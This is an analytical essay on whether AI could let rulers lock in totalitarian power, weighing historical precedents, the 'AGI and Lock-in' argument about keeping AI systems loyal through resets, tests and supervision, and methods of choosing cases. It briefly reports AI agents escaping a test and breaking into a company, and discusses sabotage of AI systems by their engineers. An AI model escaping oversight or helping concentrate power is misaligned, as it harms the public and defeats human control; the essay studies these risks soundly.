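| China, from 1949 | No defeat | Deng Xiaoping reversed many of Mao's policies | Encouraged reform | Softened after 1976, but the party still rules |
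| North Korea, from 1948 | Survived with Chinese help | Two handovers within one family | Severely restricted | Still in power |

The German case can't show how long a regime like Hitler's would last if its neighbours left it alone, because conquest was central to Nazi ideology. Caplan thinks Hitler would have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad, because he faced no serious opposition at home. But a Hitler who stayed at peace would have been a ruler with a different programme. A smaller problem is that Caplan overlooks the officers who tried to kill Hitler with a bomb in July 1944, though by then he was losing the war.

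In the Soviet Union, Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but released most of the slave labourers. Other leading communists removed him and stopped public discussion of the party's "mistakes", but they didn't bring back mass murder. By 1985 the party was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms soon got out of control. Caplan rejects the common explanation that the system fell because it didn't work, because communist rule was very secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. On the economics website Econlib (2010), he claims that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power.

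The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 counts against this. Hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Caplan could answer that the plotters were also half-hearted, or that they acted several years too late. But if any leader who falls is by definition not ruthless enough, no fallen regime could count against his theory.

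How to classify China depends on what someone wants to know. Caplan says totalitarianism ended there soon after Mao's death in 1976, because Deng let farmers work for themselves and made ideology much less important in daily life. Mao's party has stayed in power even though his values didn't last. It used the army against protesters in 1989 and has now ruled longer than the Soviet party did. The party's softening may be reversible. The article *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* uses China's digital surveillance to illustrate "postmodern totalitarianism".

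Caplan explains the softening with what he calls the totalitarian dilemma. A regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders believes in it. Future leaders lose that belief if they see richer and happier countries, so the regime has to keep them away from foreigners. But an isolated country can't borrow ideas, so it falls behind its rivals. Caplan expected isolation to keep a regime in power for a few generations before its neighbours overwhelmed it.

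North Korea is a test of this prediction. It survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and South Korea became far richer. But China protected the North, which tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so falling behind hasn't brought down the regime. In Albania, Caplan's other example of a hermit state, the communists lost power in 1992, seven years after the dictator Enver Hoxha died. Anyone who cites only North Korea leaves out Albania, where the regime fell.

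These cases are good evidence about mechanisms, especially about how much succession matters, but there are too few of them to estimate how often any outcome occurs. Only two cases meet Arendt's definition of totalitarianism, and Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation because the events were closely connected.

Caplan nonetheless gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if only one country is left. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most a 20% chance, since 25% of 20% is 5%. He had no past world governments to base the estimates on, but they show how much he relies on other countries to keep totalitarianism from lasting. A world state would have no rivals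 to fall behind, and its officials would have no richer neighbours to envy.

Caplan expected better surveillance to make little difference, because totalitarian regimes were already very stable while their leaders remained committed. He worried more about technology that could find secret doubters inside the party or keep a leader alive indefinitely.

### Whether AI could remove the causes

In his 2021 post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who argues that AI makes this the most important century in history, called lock-in one of the weakest points of his case and admitted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) supply much of the missing analysis in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and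 argue that it would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for millions of years. They say much less about whether anyone would want to build such an institution.

They first ask why past states failed, and find four main causes that AI could remove:

- Foreigners invaded or set a tempting example, but a world government would have no foreigners.
- Leaders aged and died, but AI systems needn't.
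- New technologies favoured new values, as printing helped Protestantism, but a dominant institution with loyal AI could stay ahead of any group that gained from a new technology.
- Soldiers and officials rebelled or stood aside, but loyal AI systems could replace them.

The evidence on ageing is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing were eliminated. Most dictators lose power in some other way before old age matters, so this does not necessarily contradict Caplan. Stalin and Mao died in office after decades in power, so ageing may matter mainly for the few rulers who have already defeated their rivals.

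The positive argument begins with a solid point about storing values. Computers make occasional errors, but comparing copies can correct them. If each copy of a file has an independent 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about once in 3,400, and among five copies about once in 100,000. An institution could also spread its copies around the world so that no local disaster would destroy them all. The calculation fails if the errors aren't independent, for example if someone corrupts every copy at once.

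Readers can also disagree about what a surviving text means, as readers of the Bible do. Finnveden and his colleagues therefore propose storing whole minds, either AI systems or digital copies of human brains. When a new problem arose, the institution could restart a mind in its original state and ask for its judgement. It could also give several copies the facts in different orders to check whether the order affected their judgement.

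The AI systems would then have to remain loyal, and the paper expresses less confidence that they would. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee what an advanced AI system will do. The journalist Chris Hedges cites the attack of July 2026, in which a swarm of AI agents escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The paper argues that an institution without rivals would find loyalty easier to secure, because it would need only human-level systems and could use slow, expensive checks. It could reset its systems often, test copies of them in simulated crises, and have trusted versions supervise the ones that had learned more. If some idea still changed a system's values, the institution could forbid the idea or even halt technological progress. These measures sound plausible, but they might have to work for a million years, and nobody has tried them for even ten.

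The most demanding premise is that the institution already dominates the world. In the paper's main scenario, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and let it defend itself. Discussing an earlier version of the paper in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schliesser objects that this makes the danger depend on something close to world peace, which he calls a utopian thought. He is right about that scenario, but a country that conquered or outgrew all the others wouldn't need their agreement. No totalitarian state has come close to such dominance, as 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* acknowledges. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in a 2006 article that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan thought it highly implausible that the country could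 keep the breakthrough to itself for long enough.

Even if AI removed all four causes, others might remain, and the authors don't claim their list is complete. For an institution to have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, its risk of ending would have to average about 0.00007% a year. The empires in Ciliberti's data ended at a rate of about 0.34% a year, so AI would have to reduce that risk by a factor of nearly 5,000. The authors could fairly answer that empires had no way to copy their officials or restore them to an earlier state.

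A shorter lock-in requires much less stability. A risk of 0.7% a year gives a regime an even chance of lasting a century, and the average empire did better than that without any AI. *AGI and Lock-in* also describes how a short lock-in could grow into a long one. AI might make wars and political upheavals happen so fast that rulers would need much stronger protection just to survive their natural lifetimes. Once they had that protection, they could extend it with little extra effort. This route is more believable than a plan for a million years because it requires only that rulers fear losing power.

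### Qin Legalism and Han Confucianism

The philosopher William MacAskill focuses more on values than on rulers. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares history to molten glass, which is easy to shape until it cools. His example is the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China, when rival thinkers competed for kings' support. Confucians taught ritual and moral example, Legalists wanted strict laws and a powerful state, and Mohists thought people should care about others as much as about themselves.

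The Legalist state of Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BCE and suppressed the other schools of thought, but its dynasty fell after 15 years. The Han dynasty then adopted Confucianism. *What is value lock-in*, the script of a video about MacAskill's idea, says that all later dynasties embraced it until the last one ended in 1912. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a period like the Hundred Schools of Thought, and that AI could make the winning ideas last for millions of years.

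Many historians would agree that Confucianism was influential for an extraordinarily long time, but saying that it defeated Legalism is too simple. According to Hui's review of *The Confucian-Legalist State*, a 2015 book by the sociologist Dingxin Zhao, Zhao argues that the Han government drew moral legitimacy from Confucianism while continuing to use Legalist methods. In his view, Qin had been unstable because the state was so strong that nobody else in society could check it. Zhao's theory is also sweeping, and another review of the book warns that historians are eager to find cases where such theories fail. Some historians, including Michael Nylan, doubt that the Han court ever imposed a single Confucian orthodoxy.

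Confucian orthodoxy also loosened again several times. According to the London Review of Books' *A Singular Entity*, disorder brought intellectual ferment in all the major dynasties. Buddhism spread widely after the Han dynasty fell, and about a thousand years later Confucians of the Song dynasty changed their doctrine partly in response to it. Confucianism kept its name and sacred books, but what officials believed changed a great deal between 100 BCE and 1900, so whether it counts as a case of lock-in depends on which of these is measured.

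Schliesser points out that historians also call the end of the Hundred Schools era the Warring States period. He thinks the lack of an empire helped keep the competition open, because thinkers whom one king rejected could go to another. He criticises MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and neglecting institutions. Writing, for example, preserved old ideas but also greatly increased the number of new ones.

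The later history of Confucianism supports Schliesser's emphasis on institutions. For most of the last thousand years of imperial rule, men who wanted high office usually had to pass examinations on Confucian texts. Ambitious families paid for a Confucian education, and the examiners had passed the examinations themselves. AI could entrench an ideology in a similar way if one government or company controlled the systems that taught students and chose officials. This would be less likely if people could choose among competing systems, as scholars of the Warring States could choose which king to serve.

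This makes the Chinese case useful evidence of a mechanism, and proof that an official doctrine can outlast many governments. It isn't evidence of how often doctrines become entrenched, since MacAskill's readers hear about Confucianism because it lasted. A writer seeking an example of lock-in in 215 BCE would probably have chosen Legalism. The case is also weak evidence that a small group can choose the values of the future. Qin's First Emperor tried this by force, and his dynasty fell within four years of his death.

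### The technocracy movement

A count of how often ideologies take hold would have to include those that attracted many followers but never gained power. One example is the technocracy movement, which was briefly very popular in the United States and Canada in the early 1930s. Its main organisation, Technocracy Incorporated, wanted scientists and engineers to run a society without elections, politicians, banks or money. The engineers would manage the supply of goods for everyone, and people would have numbers instead of names.

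The historian Jill Lepore connects this movement to Silicon Valley in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). In an interview with Hedges, she describes Elon Musk's grandfather, Joshua Haldeman, who led the technocrats in Canada until the government outlawed the movement and briefly imprisoned him. He moved his family to South Africa in 1950. Lepore believes that government by machine came about largely by accident, but that a few owners of technology companies now want to replace democratic states with their own rule. She calls the result a "fantasy half built", a phrase Joanna Kavenna quotes in a review of the book.

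The family connection is weak evidence, because Haldeman died when Musk was two. The ideas are a better link, since the technocrats trusted engineers more than voters and promised plenty for everyone, and Musk wrote in 2019 about building a "Martian Technocracy". But this resemblance doesn't prove that one set of ideas came from the other. Defenders of today's technology companies can also say that the technocrats openly wanted to abolish elections, whereas Musk and other owners spend money trying to win them.

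Kirkus Reviews, describing Lepore's book, calls technocracy a variety of fascism. The technocrats and the Nazis both rejected democracy, but the Nazis had stormtroopers and the votes of other parties in 1933, while the technocrats had no armed followers and no allies in government. The technocrats' leader, Howard Scott, gave a disastrous radio speech in January 1933, and two months later Franklin Roosevelt took office and offered relief while keeping elections. The historian William Akin gives Roosevelt less weight and argues that the technocrats failed because they never worked out how to gain power.

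Akin's explanation makes the precedent less reassuring about AI. The technocrats had a detailed plan for running the economy but controlled none of it. The owners of AI companies already control systems that governments and businesses use, so they start with some of the power that the technocrats lacked. If the movement instead failed because of Roosevelt's relief programmes, the precedent is more hopeful, because an elected government could again take away an ideology's appeal by relieving the hardship behind it. But one case can't show how often that works, and in Germany the same Depression helped to bring the Nazis to power.

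## Does AI remove the limits on earlier rulers?

Hitler needed other parties' votes, Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans, and the East India Company needed Bengal's taxpayers. If AI lets a ruler manage without such people, all these precedents may understate the danger. The argument goes like this:

1. Every ruler so far has needed many other people to fight, administer and pay taxes.
2. Those people could refuse, and this limited what rulers could do.
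3. Capable AI could do the same work without refusing.
4. So history understates how far a few people could concentrate power.

### From Hume to Ball

The first premise is very old. Freestone, in *The perennial alignment problem*, cites Aristotle's observation that Athens had come to depend on the ordinary men who rowed its warships. In the 1740s Hume, in *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, asked why the many submit so easily to the few when the many are always stronger. He answered that rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". People obey because they think the government benefits them or has a right to rule. Hume thought fear could not replace opinion, because a tyrant acting alone can hurt only the few people within his reach. To frighten anyone else, he needs helpers who already accept his authority.

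An army of machines would extend that reach without human helpers. Hannah Arendt wrote in *On Violence* that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and that only robot soldiers could change this (quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics*, 2013). In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), she had quoted a forecast that such soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". More than fifty years later, armies still consist mainly of people, so an earlier version of the third premise was wrong about timing.

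*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, August 2026; also published as *These Parchment Barriers*) extends the idea from soldiers to the whole state. Ball says it is possible that autonomous weapons will replace soldiers and police, AI will run the bureaucracy, and the government will get its revenue from the output of data centres instead of people's wages. He thinks people could then lose their influence even if they kept voting.

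Ball quotes Hume as saying that rulers have nothing to support them but "[popular] opinion". Ball added the word "popular", which changes the meaning. Hume goes on to say that the sultan of Egypt might drive his "harmless subjects, like brute beasts", against their will, as long as he led his mamluks, or slave soldiers, by their opinion. So Hume thought a ruler could ignore the opinion of nearly everyone if he kept the loyalty of the people with weapons.

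The first premise is therefore too strong as Ball uses it. Rulers have always needed some armed supporters, but not always the consent of the public. Hume's sultan could already ignore most of his subjects, so AI would give rulers something new only if it let them do without armed supporters too.

### Slave soldiers and mercenaries

The sultans of medieval Egypt became less dependent on their subjects by buying boys from the Eurasian steppe, converting them to Islam and training them as cavalry. These mamluks had no relatives in Egypt and owed their careers to their owner, so he could use them against his subjects or his own cousins. But in 1250, within months of Sultan al-Salih Ayyub's death, his mamluks murdered his son. They soon took the throne, and mamluk sultans ruled until 1517. There were nearly fifty of them, and they reigned for about six years on average.

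In a 2013 article, the political scientist Lisa Blaydes and the economist Eric Chaney compared rulers in Western Europe and the Muslim world. They found that European kings came to stay in power longer than Muslim rulers, and suggest that the Muslim rulers' use of slave soldiers, or mamluks, helps to explain why. A sultan with mamluks didn't have to bargain with local landowners, whereas a European king had to bargain with the lords who supplied his troops. These bargains restricted the king but also gave powerful people a reason to keep him. This supports Ball's claim that rulers share power when they need to. It is also evidence against the idea that a ruler could stay in power forever with a small guard, because the sultans became less secure when they stopped depending on their subjects.

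Employers of mercenaries had similar trouble. The republic that briefly governed Milan hired Francesco Sforza to fight for it in the late 1440s, and in 1450 he made himself duke.

Some rulers replaced soldiers they couldn't trust. The Ottoman sultans' janissaries began as slave soldiers and became a powerful interest group. When Selim III built a modern army alongside them, they helped to overthrow him in 1807. Mahmud II tried again, and in June 1826 he destroyed the janissaries with artillery. But the old limit returned because the new soldiers were also people who could refuse orders, and army officers helped to depose two of Mahmud's successors, in 1876 and 1909. The limit would not return in the same way if the replacements were machines that obeyed one man.

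The second premise also needs a qualification, because being needed protects people only if they can refuse without being killed and nobody can easily take their place. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who used to work at Anthropic, told Rob Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because those states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. The sugar plantations of the Caribbean are a counterexample. Their owners couldn't grow sugar without enslaved workers, yet deaths exceeded births in most of the colonies, and owners bought more people from Africa. They could replace any particular worker, and they had militias to punish a strike.

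### Oil and the "intelligence curse"

Oil states are the closest test of what happens when a government no longer needs taxpayers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that oil exporters were less democratic, even after he controlled for income, religion and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. He estimated that being as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy. Ross found some evidence for three explanations: oil governments could tax lightly and buy support, they could spend more on security forces, and their people were slower to move into the kinds of jobs that tend to go with demands for democracy.

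Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. Oil-rich countries may be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. They found that countries didn't generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil, and some of their results suggested the opposite. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appears in the same data after about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. That is a plausible reason to divide the data there, but Andersen and Ross did so after seeing a result that went against Ross's view, so their finding deserves some caution. Anar Ahmadov's statistical review of 29 studies, also from 2014, found a negative association between oil and democracy overall, with large differences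 between regions.

When Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes compared countries with their own past in a 2015 study, oil seemed to protect dictators mainly against rivals who wanted to set up a different dictatorship, perhaps because oil revenue paid for a bigger military. This fits Hume's version of the argument better than Ball's, since the people the dictators had most reason to fear were other armed men.

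Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the research on oil to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They argue that governments and companies fund schools and health care and treat people decently largely because productive people make them richer. If AI produced the income instead, they would have less reason to do so. Drago and Laine don't treat the curse as unavoidable, because Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil and has remained a democracy.

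The comparison is useful but tests only part of the argument. Oil can free a government from needing taxes, but the government still needs people to patrol the streets and process permits. Most employed Kuwaiti citizens work for the state, and citizens receive free health care and generous subsidies. So a government that doesn't need people's taxes may still treat them well, either to buy their support or because it needs their labour. AI would remove the second motive and leave the first, if anybody's support still mattered. If Andersen and Ross are right about nationalisation, it also matters who collects the money. Profits from AI would go first to private companies, so a government would have to tax or seize those profits before it could fund itself with them.

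Even the Shah of Iran's oil income depended on people. In late 1978, a strike by some 37,000 oil workers cut production from about six million barrels a day to around 1.5 million. On 11 February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and the monarchy fell. A government that got its income from automated data centres would not face such a strike unless the centres still needed workers.

### Watching the henchmen

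Rulers who need subordinates have usually tried to pick loyal ones. Gunitsky (2026) writes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that an able general is also the one best placed to lead a coup, so dictators promote mediocre people they can trust and end up with a state that governs badly. Political scientists call this the trade-off between loyalty and competence. Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier argue in Foreign Affairs that AI could let dictators escape it by watching their subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

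China has tried the first with a system called Zero Trust. It compared data from more than 150 government databases, looking for signs such as unusual spending, and caught 8,721 officials for offences like embezzlement and nepotism. Gunitsky says it probably worked too well, and that local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials being monitored. If so, it is a good example of people refusing to let a machine control them.

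The evidence for that reading is weaker than it sounds. Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* reported that Zero Trust operated in only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of China's counties. Most of the officials it caught kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment, according to Fanatical Futurist (2019). The system also had faults. Futurism's *Did it work too well?* quoted one of its researchers, who said it was bad at explaining how it reached its conclusions and needed a human to work closely with it. Local governments may have dropped it for either reason.

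Beijing didn't give up on the idea either. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes a national campaign that uses newer tools such as DeepSeek. In January 2025, investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator after AI flagged suspicious bidding for public projects (The Standard, *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*). So the rollback shows that local officials could remove one system for a while, not that they could stop the central government from watching them.

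Plotters are harder to catch than embezzlers because they are much rarer. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that any system that predicts disloyalty must either accuse many innocent people or miss real threats. Suppose an army has 100,000 officers, of whom 100 are plotting, and the system catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 plotters and 999 loyal officers, so only about 8% of those it flags are guilty. If the ruler purges them all, he gives the friends of those 999 loyal officers a reason to join the ten plotters he missed. A stricter setting might wrongly flag only 0.1% of loyal officers, or about 100, but catch only half the plotters, leaving 50 in place. These numbers are invented, and better AI would improve them, but the problem gets worse as plotters become rarer.

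Two articles in the Journal of Democracy disagree about how much AI surveillance will achieve. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, fears that autocrats will root out officials who stall, leak or refuse orders, unless democracies give those officials new legal protection. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that after software finds a dissident, someone still has to make the arrest, and that person can shirk or defect. Nagawa is probably right about civil servants who do all their work on a computer. Lian's point holds for soldiers like those who hesitated at South Korea's parliament in 2024, but only until machines can do their job.

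Dictatorships seem to have become more durable since digital tools spread. According to figures from Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, quoted by Democracy Digest, the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and has ruled for nearly 25 years since then. CNAS (2020) adds that governments can use software to monitor people's messages and movements with far fewer staff than East Germany's secret police needed. But much of the foreign sponsorship of coups also ended with the Cold War. A fall in the number of new dictatorships would also raise their average age, even if each were as fragile as before. The figures are consistent with digital surveillance keeping rulers in power, but they are weak evidence for it.

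### The people who run the machines

A ruler who replaced subordinates with AI would no longer have to watch them. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters aren't real people and "won't get arrested". Such presenters also won't protest on air, as the journalist Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she walked into a live broadcast with an anti-war sign. Russia's minister for digital development has suggested that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents run half of its federal government's operations within two years. These are promises, and governments often miss their targets for new technology.

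Gunitsky and Schneier think such plans only change whom the ruler depends on. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and a dictator can't judge whether they do it honestly. The engineers could delay a warning of a coup by a few hours or make a camera network fail at a convenient moment. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' guards, who sold the throne to the highest bidder in 193 CE.

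Governments already behave as if AI engineers were hard to replace. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia gave technology workers cheap mortgages and exempted them from conscription. China uses more coercion. Leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need permission to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the founders of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, can't leave China at all. But scarcity doesn't necessarily bring political power. There is no sign that Russian engineers gained any influence over the war, and nobody has yet documented a case in which engineers brought down a ruler by sabotaging his AI.

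Renting AI from abroad may protect a ruler from his own officers, but it requires him to trust foreigners. OpenAI and Oracle, which are subject to American law, will operate the Emirates' huge new data centre. Gunitsky compares this to the Byzantine emperors' Varangian Guard, whose foreign soldiers had no relatives in rival factions. Unlike the Varangians, though, OpenAI has a powerful government behind it, so renting may leave a ruler dependent on the American government. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic had to shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

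Gunitsky limits his claim to the foreseeable future, and mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI would soon run itself. Forethought goes further and suggests that a new ruler could replace even the people who had supported his coup. If AI could maintain and check other AI, the engineers would become as dispensable as the soldiers. The ruler would still have to know that his systems were loyal to him, and if he can't judge an engineer's work, he will find it hard to judge a machine's. He might be depending on whoever trained the systems years earlier. This uncertainty would probably deter a cautious ruler more than a desperate one.

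The third premise also assumes that the machines would obey a person. Astral Codex Ten discusses training military AI to support democracy, so that it would refuse an unlawful order as a loyal soldier might. Such AI would replace people without removing the limit on rulers. But voters would have to trust the machines' judgement, and whoever controlled the training could change that judgement.

### The lords who missed the factories

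Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the new entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Duvenaud thinks they even ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. He also cites kings, who once held absolute power but became figureheads. He uses these examples to warn that people who own AI on paper may not keep its benefits, but the examples also suggest that today's powerful people may not be the ones who gain from AI.

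The history is more complicated than Duvenaud suggests, and he says he isn't sure of it. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's richest people until about 1880. Some owned coal mines or the land under growing cities, and farm rents rose for much of the century. Landowners lost heavily only after the 1870s, when cheap American grain arrived. But their share of the nation's wealth had been shrinking for much longer, so Duvenaud is right about their relative wealth, which matters most for power.

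The English monarchy is a poor fit. The Bill of Rights of 1689 stopped kings from raising taxes without Parliament's consent, decades before there were factories. Kings lost power because they needed money from people who could refuse, so this example belongs with Ball's argument.

Hume suggests how new wealth turns into power. He observed that a government can last for ages while a rich group has no share in it, but if the constitution gives that group even a small share, its members can gradually enlarge that share, as the House of Commons had done. British manufacturers later had a small share of this kind, and they gained many more seats in Parliament after the electoral reform of 1832. The founders of AI companies already have money, lobbyists and friends in government.

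The most important difference for the argument about AI is where the new wealth came from. Landowners didn't control the inventions, and a cotton mill needed little land, so thousands of newcomers could build one. If newcomers can build AI just as easily, today's leaders may lose power as the aristocrats did. If AI requires scarce chips and data centres that a few companies already own, those companies start with control of the new source of wealth, which the aristocrats lacked. The precedent doesn't show that power will end up widely spread in either case, because nineteenth-century newcomers needed millions of workers, who formed unions and won the vote, but an owner of automated factories would not need such a workforce.

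### Rivals with the same machines

Much of the argument seems to assume that only the ruler has AI. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein (2026) finds that AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency but also helps activists organise and expose corruption. In a discussion hosted by the political scientist Rory Truex, Molly Roberts recalled that people had expected social media to be good for democracy, but it helped both protesters and governments. She expects much the same from AI.

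So far the record is mixed. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* acknowledges that surveillance has made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. In Xinjiang, surveillance supports severe repression of the Uyghurs. But in November 2022, people in several heavily monitored Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and the government abandoned the policy within weeks.

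This objection is weaker than it looks against a ruler who has fully replaced workers and soldiers with machines. Protesters usually win by persuading workers to strike and soldiers to disobey. An AI that helps bring a million people onto the streets would do them little good if machines ran the factories and guarded the ruler. They would need AI that could disable those machines or match them in a fight, and that takes computing power as well as access to a chatbot.

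Rivals with their own armies and data centres, whether foreign states, companies or parts of the same government, are a more serious obstacle. But strong rivals don't guarantee freedom. Several warlords with AI would check one another but could still treat everyone else badly. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that AI could make the state despotic, or could empower private groups so much that the state loses its authority.

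### Claiming both precedent and novelty

If AI breaks every precedent, history gives no grounds for either reassurance or alarm. A writer who cites Cortés as a warning but dismisses every fallen dictator because none of them had AI is keeping only the cases that suit the argument.

A consistent argument can still use past cases to show that some condition limited rulers, and evidence about AI to show that the condition may disappear. Nothing AI does later could make the first claim false, because it is about the past. But it follows only that one limit would be gone. Suppose a ruler has a 7% chance of losing power each year, which would give him about 14 years on average, roughly what Chinese emperors managed. Suppose also that 5 of the 7 percentage points (an invented split) come from soldiers, officials or taxpayers refusing to cooperate. If AI removed all 5, his average would rise to 50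 years. If hacking, faulty systems and treacherous engineers added back 3, it would be 20. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that AI could remove several causes of rulers' downfall at once, but the example shows why removing even the main cause wouldn't by itself make anyone's rule permanent.

Other inferences from history depend on whether they needed the missing condition:

| Inference from history | If AI replaces the people who could refuse |
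|---|---|
| Refusal by soldiers and officials has brought down rulers | Still true of the past |
| Nobody has ever ruled the world, so nobody will | Fails, if lack of cooperation was what stopped them |
| Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, so the risk is small | Fails, if loyal soldiers were the reason |
| Small groups have seized whole countries, so it is possible | Survives, if they didn't rely on people whom AI would replace |
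| A ruler's guards can overthrow him | Survives while anyone still has to run the machines |
| Dividing command between several people prevents a seizure | Survives only if the machines enforce the division |

People most often go wrong on the fourth row, by assuming that if plotters could win when soldiers were able to refuse, they could certainly win when soldiers can't. This holds only for seizures that succeeded in spite of people's freedom to choose, and many succeeded because of it. The ten soldiers in Ghana needed other officers to guess that they would win, and Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans to join him. A writer who excludes Spain's failed coup because soldiers will no longer be able to refuse should also exclude these successes, since they too depended on what people decided.

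A past frequency also can't be reused once the conditions behind it have changed, although the changes may show whether it should be higher or lower. If AI only removed obstacles to coups, the past rate of coups in mature democracies would be a minimum estimate of the future rate. But AI may also help governments detect plots, so it isn't certain that the rate would rise.

Finally, AI probably won't replace everyone at once. A ruler who used it to replace 90% of an army of 100,000 would still need the other 10,000, and each of them would matter more than before. Soldiers and officials who see their replacement coming could also resist while they still have weapons and jobs, as the janissaries did in 1807. The precedents about coups and disobedient officials apply fairly well to this transition, when people would still be deciding whether to let a ruler replace them.

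## Methods for choosing cases before knowing what they show

Writers who choose precedents by hand can usually find some that suit their argument, even if they aren't trying to. Political scientists and forecasters have developed procedures that leave less of the choice to the writer. Each procedure prevents some errors but not others, so they work best together.

### Two lists on a sheet of paper

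Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught American officials how to use history, published the simplest procedure in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before officials think about the past, they sort their beliefs about the present into what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. Then, for each precedent that has come to mind, they make one list of its similarities to the present and another of its differences.

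Neustadt and May use the swine flu scare of 1976 as an example. A soldier died at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated over 40 million people, but no epidemic came. A list of differences between 1918 and 1976 would have included antibiotics, which doctors in 1918 didn't have, and the lack of any sign that the virus was spreading outside the base. One doctor, Russell Alexander, asked his colleagues what new evidence would make them change the plan. Neustadt and May recommend asking this about every presumption.

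Listing likenesses and differences makes it harder to act on one striking likeness. But it doesn't help people find precedents they haven't thought of, and they still choose what to list, so someone who fears AI companies could list ten likenesses to the East India Company and two trivial differences.

### Cases in which nothing happened

A researcher who has studied only successful coups needs negative cases, in which a coup could have happened but didn't. Almost every country has had no coup in almost every year, so she has to decide which of these years without a coup to count. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise choosing only cases in which the outcome was possible. She therefore keeps a case if at least one suspected cause was present, unless a known condition ruled out a coup.

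Irrelevant cases can distort a comparison. Suppose that 6 of 10 companies with private armies defied their governments, and 2 of 10 companies without armies did. Armies then seem to triple the risk of defiance. Adding a thousand bakeries, none of which had an army or defied its government, lowers the rate among companies without armies from 20% to about 0.2%, and armies then seem to multiply the risk by about 300.

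The choice of negative cases can also reverse a conclusion. When Geddes tested Skocpol's theory of revolutions in Latin America, she found eight lost wars, only one of which was followed by a revolution, and two revolutions without a lost war. Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, accepts that this is compelling evidence against foreign threat as a necessary or sufficient cause. But foreign threat might still make revolution more likely. Whether one revolution in eight defeats (12.5%) is a high rate depends on how often revolutions happened without a defeat. If there were ten periods without a defeat in which revolution was possible, the rate without defeat was 20%, but if there were 70, it was only 3%. Defeat would appear to raise the risk of revolution only in the second case.

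One researcher who applied the possibility principle had trouble deciding which cases counted as possible. *Appendix F*, from a political science book on government intervention, explains that Mahoney and Goertz let the analyst choose how strong a cause must be to count as present. The researcher tried the median and then the average of each cause as the threshold, but either one excluded only a negligible number of cases. The researcher therefore identified the cases in which intervention had been most likely and drew four of them at random. The researcher worries little about including irrelevant cases because they make a real relationship look weaker, but the bakery example shows that they can also make one look stronger.

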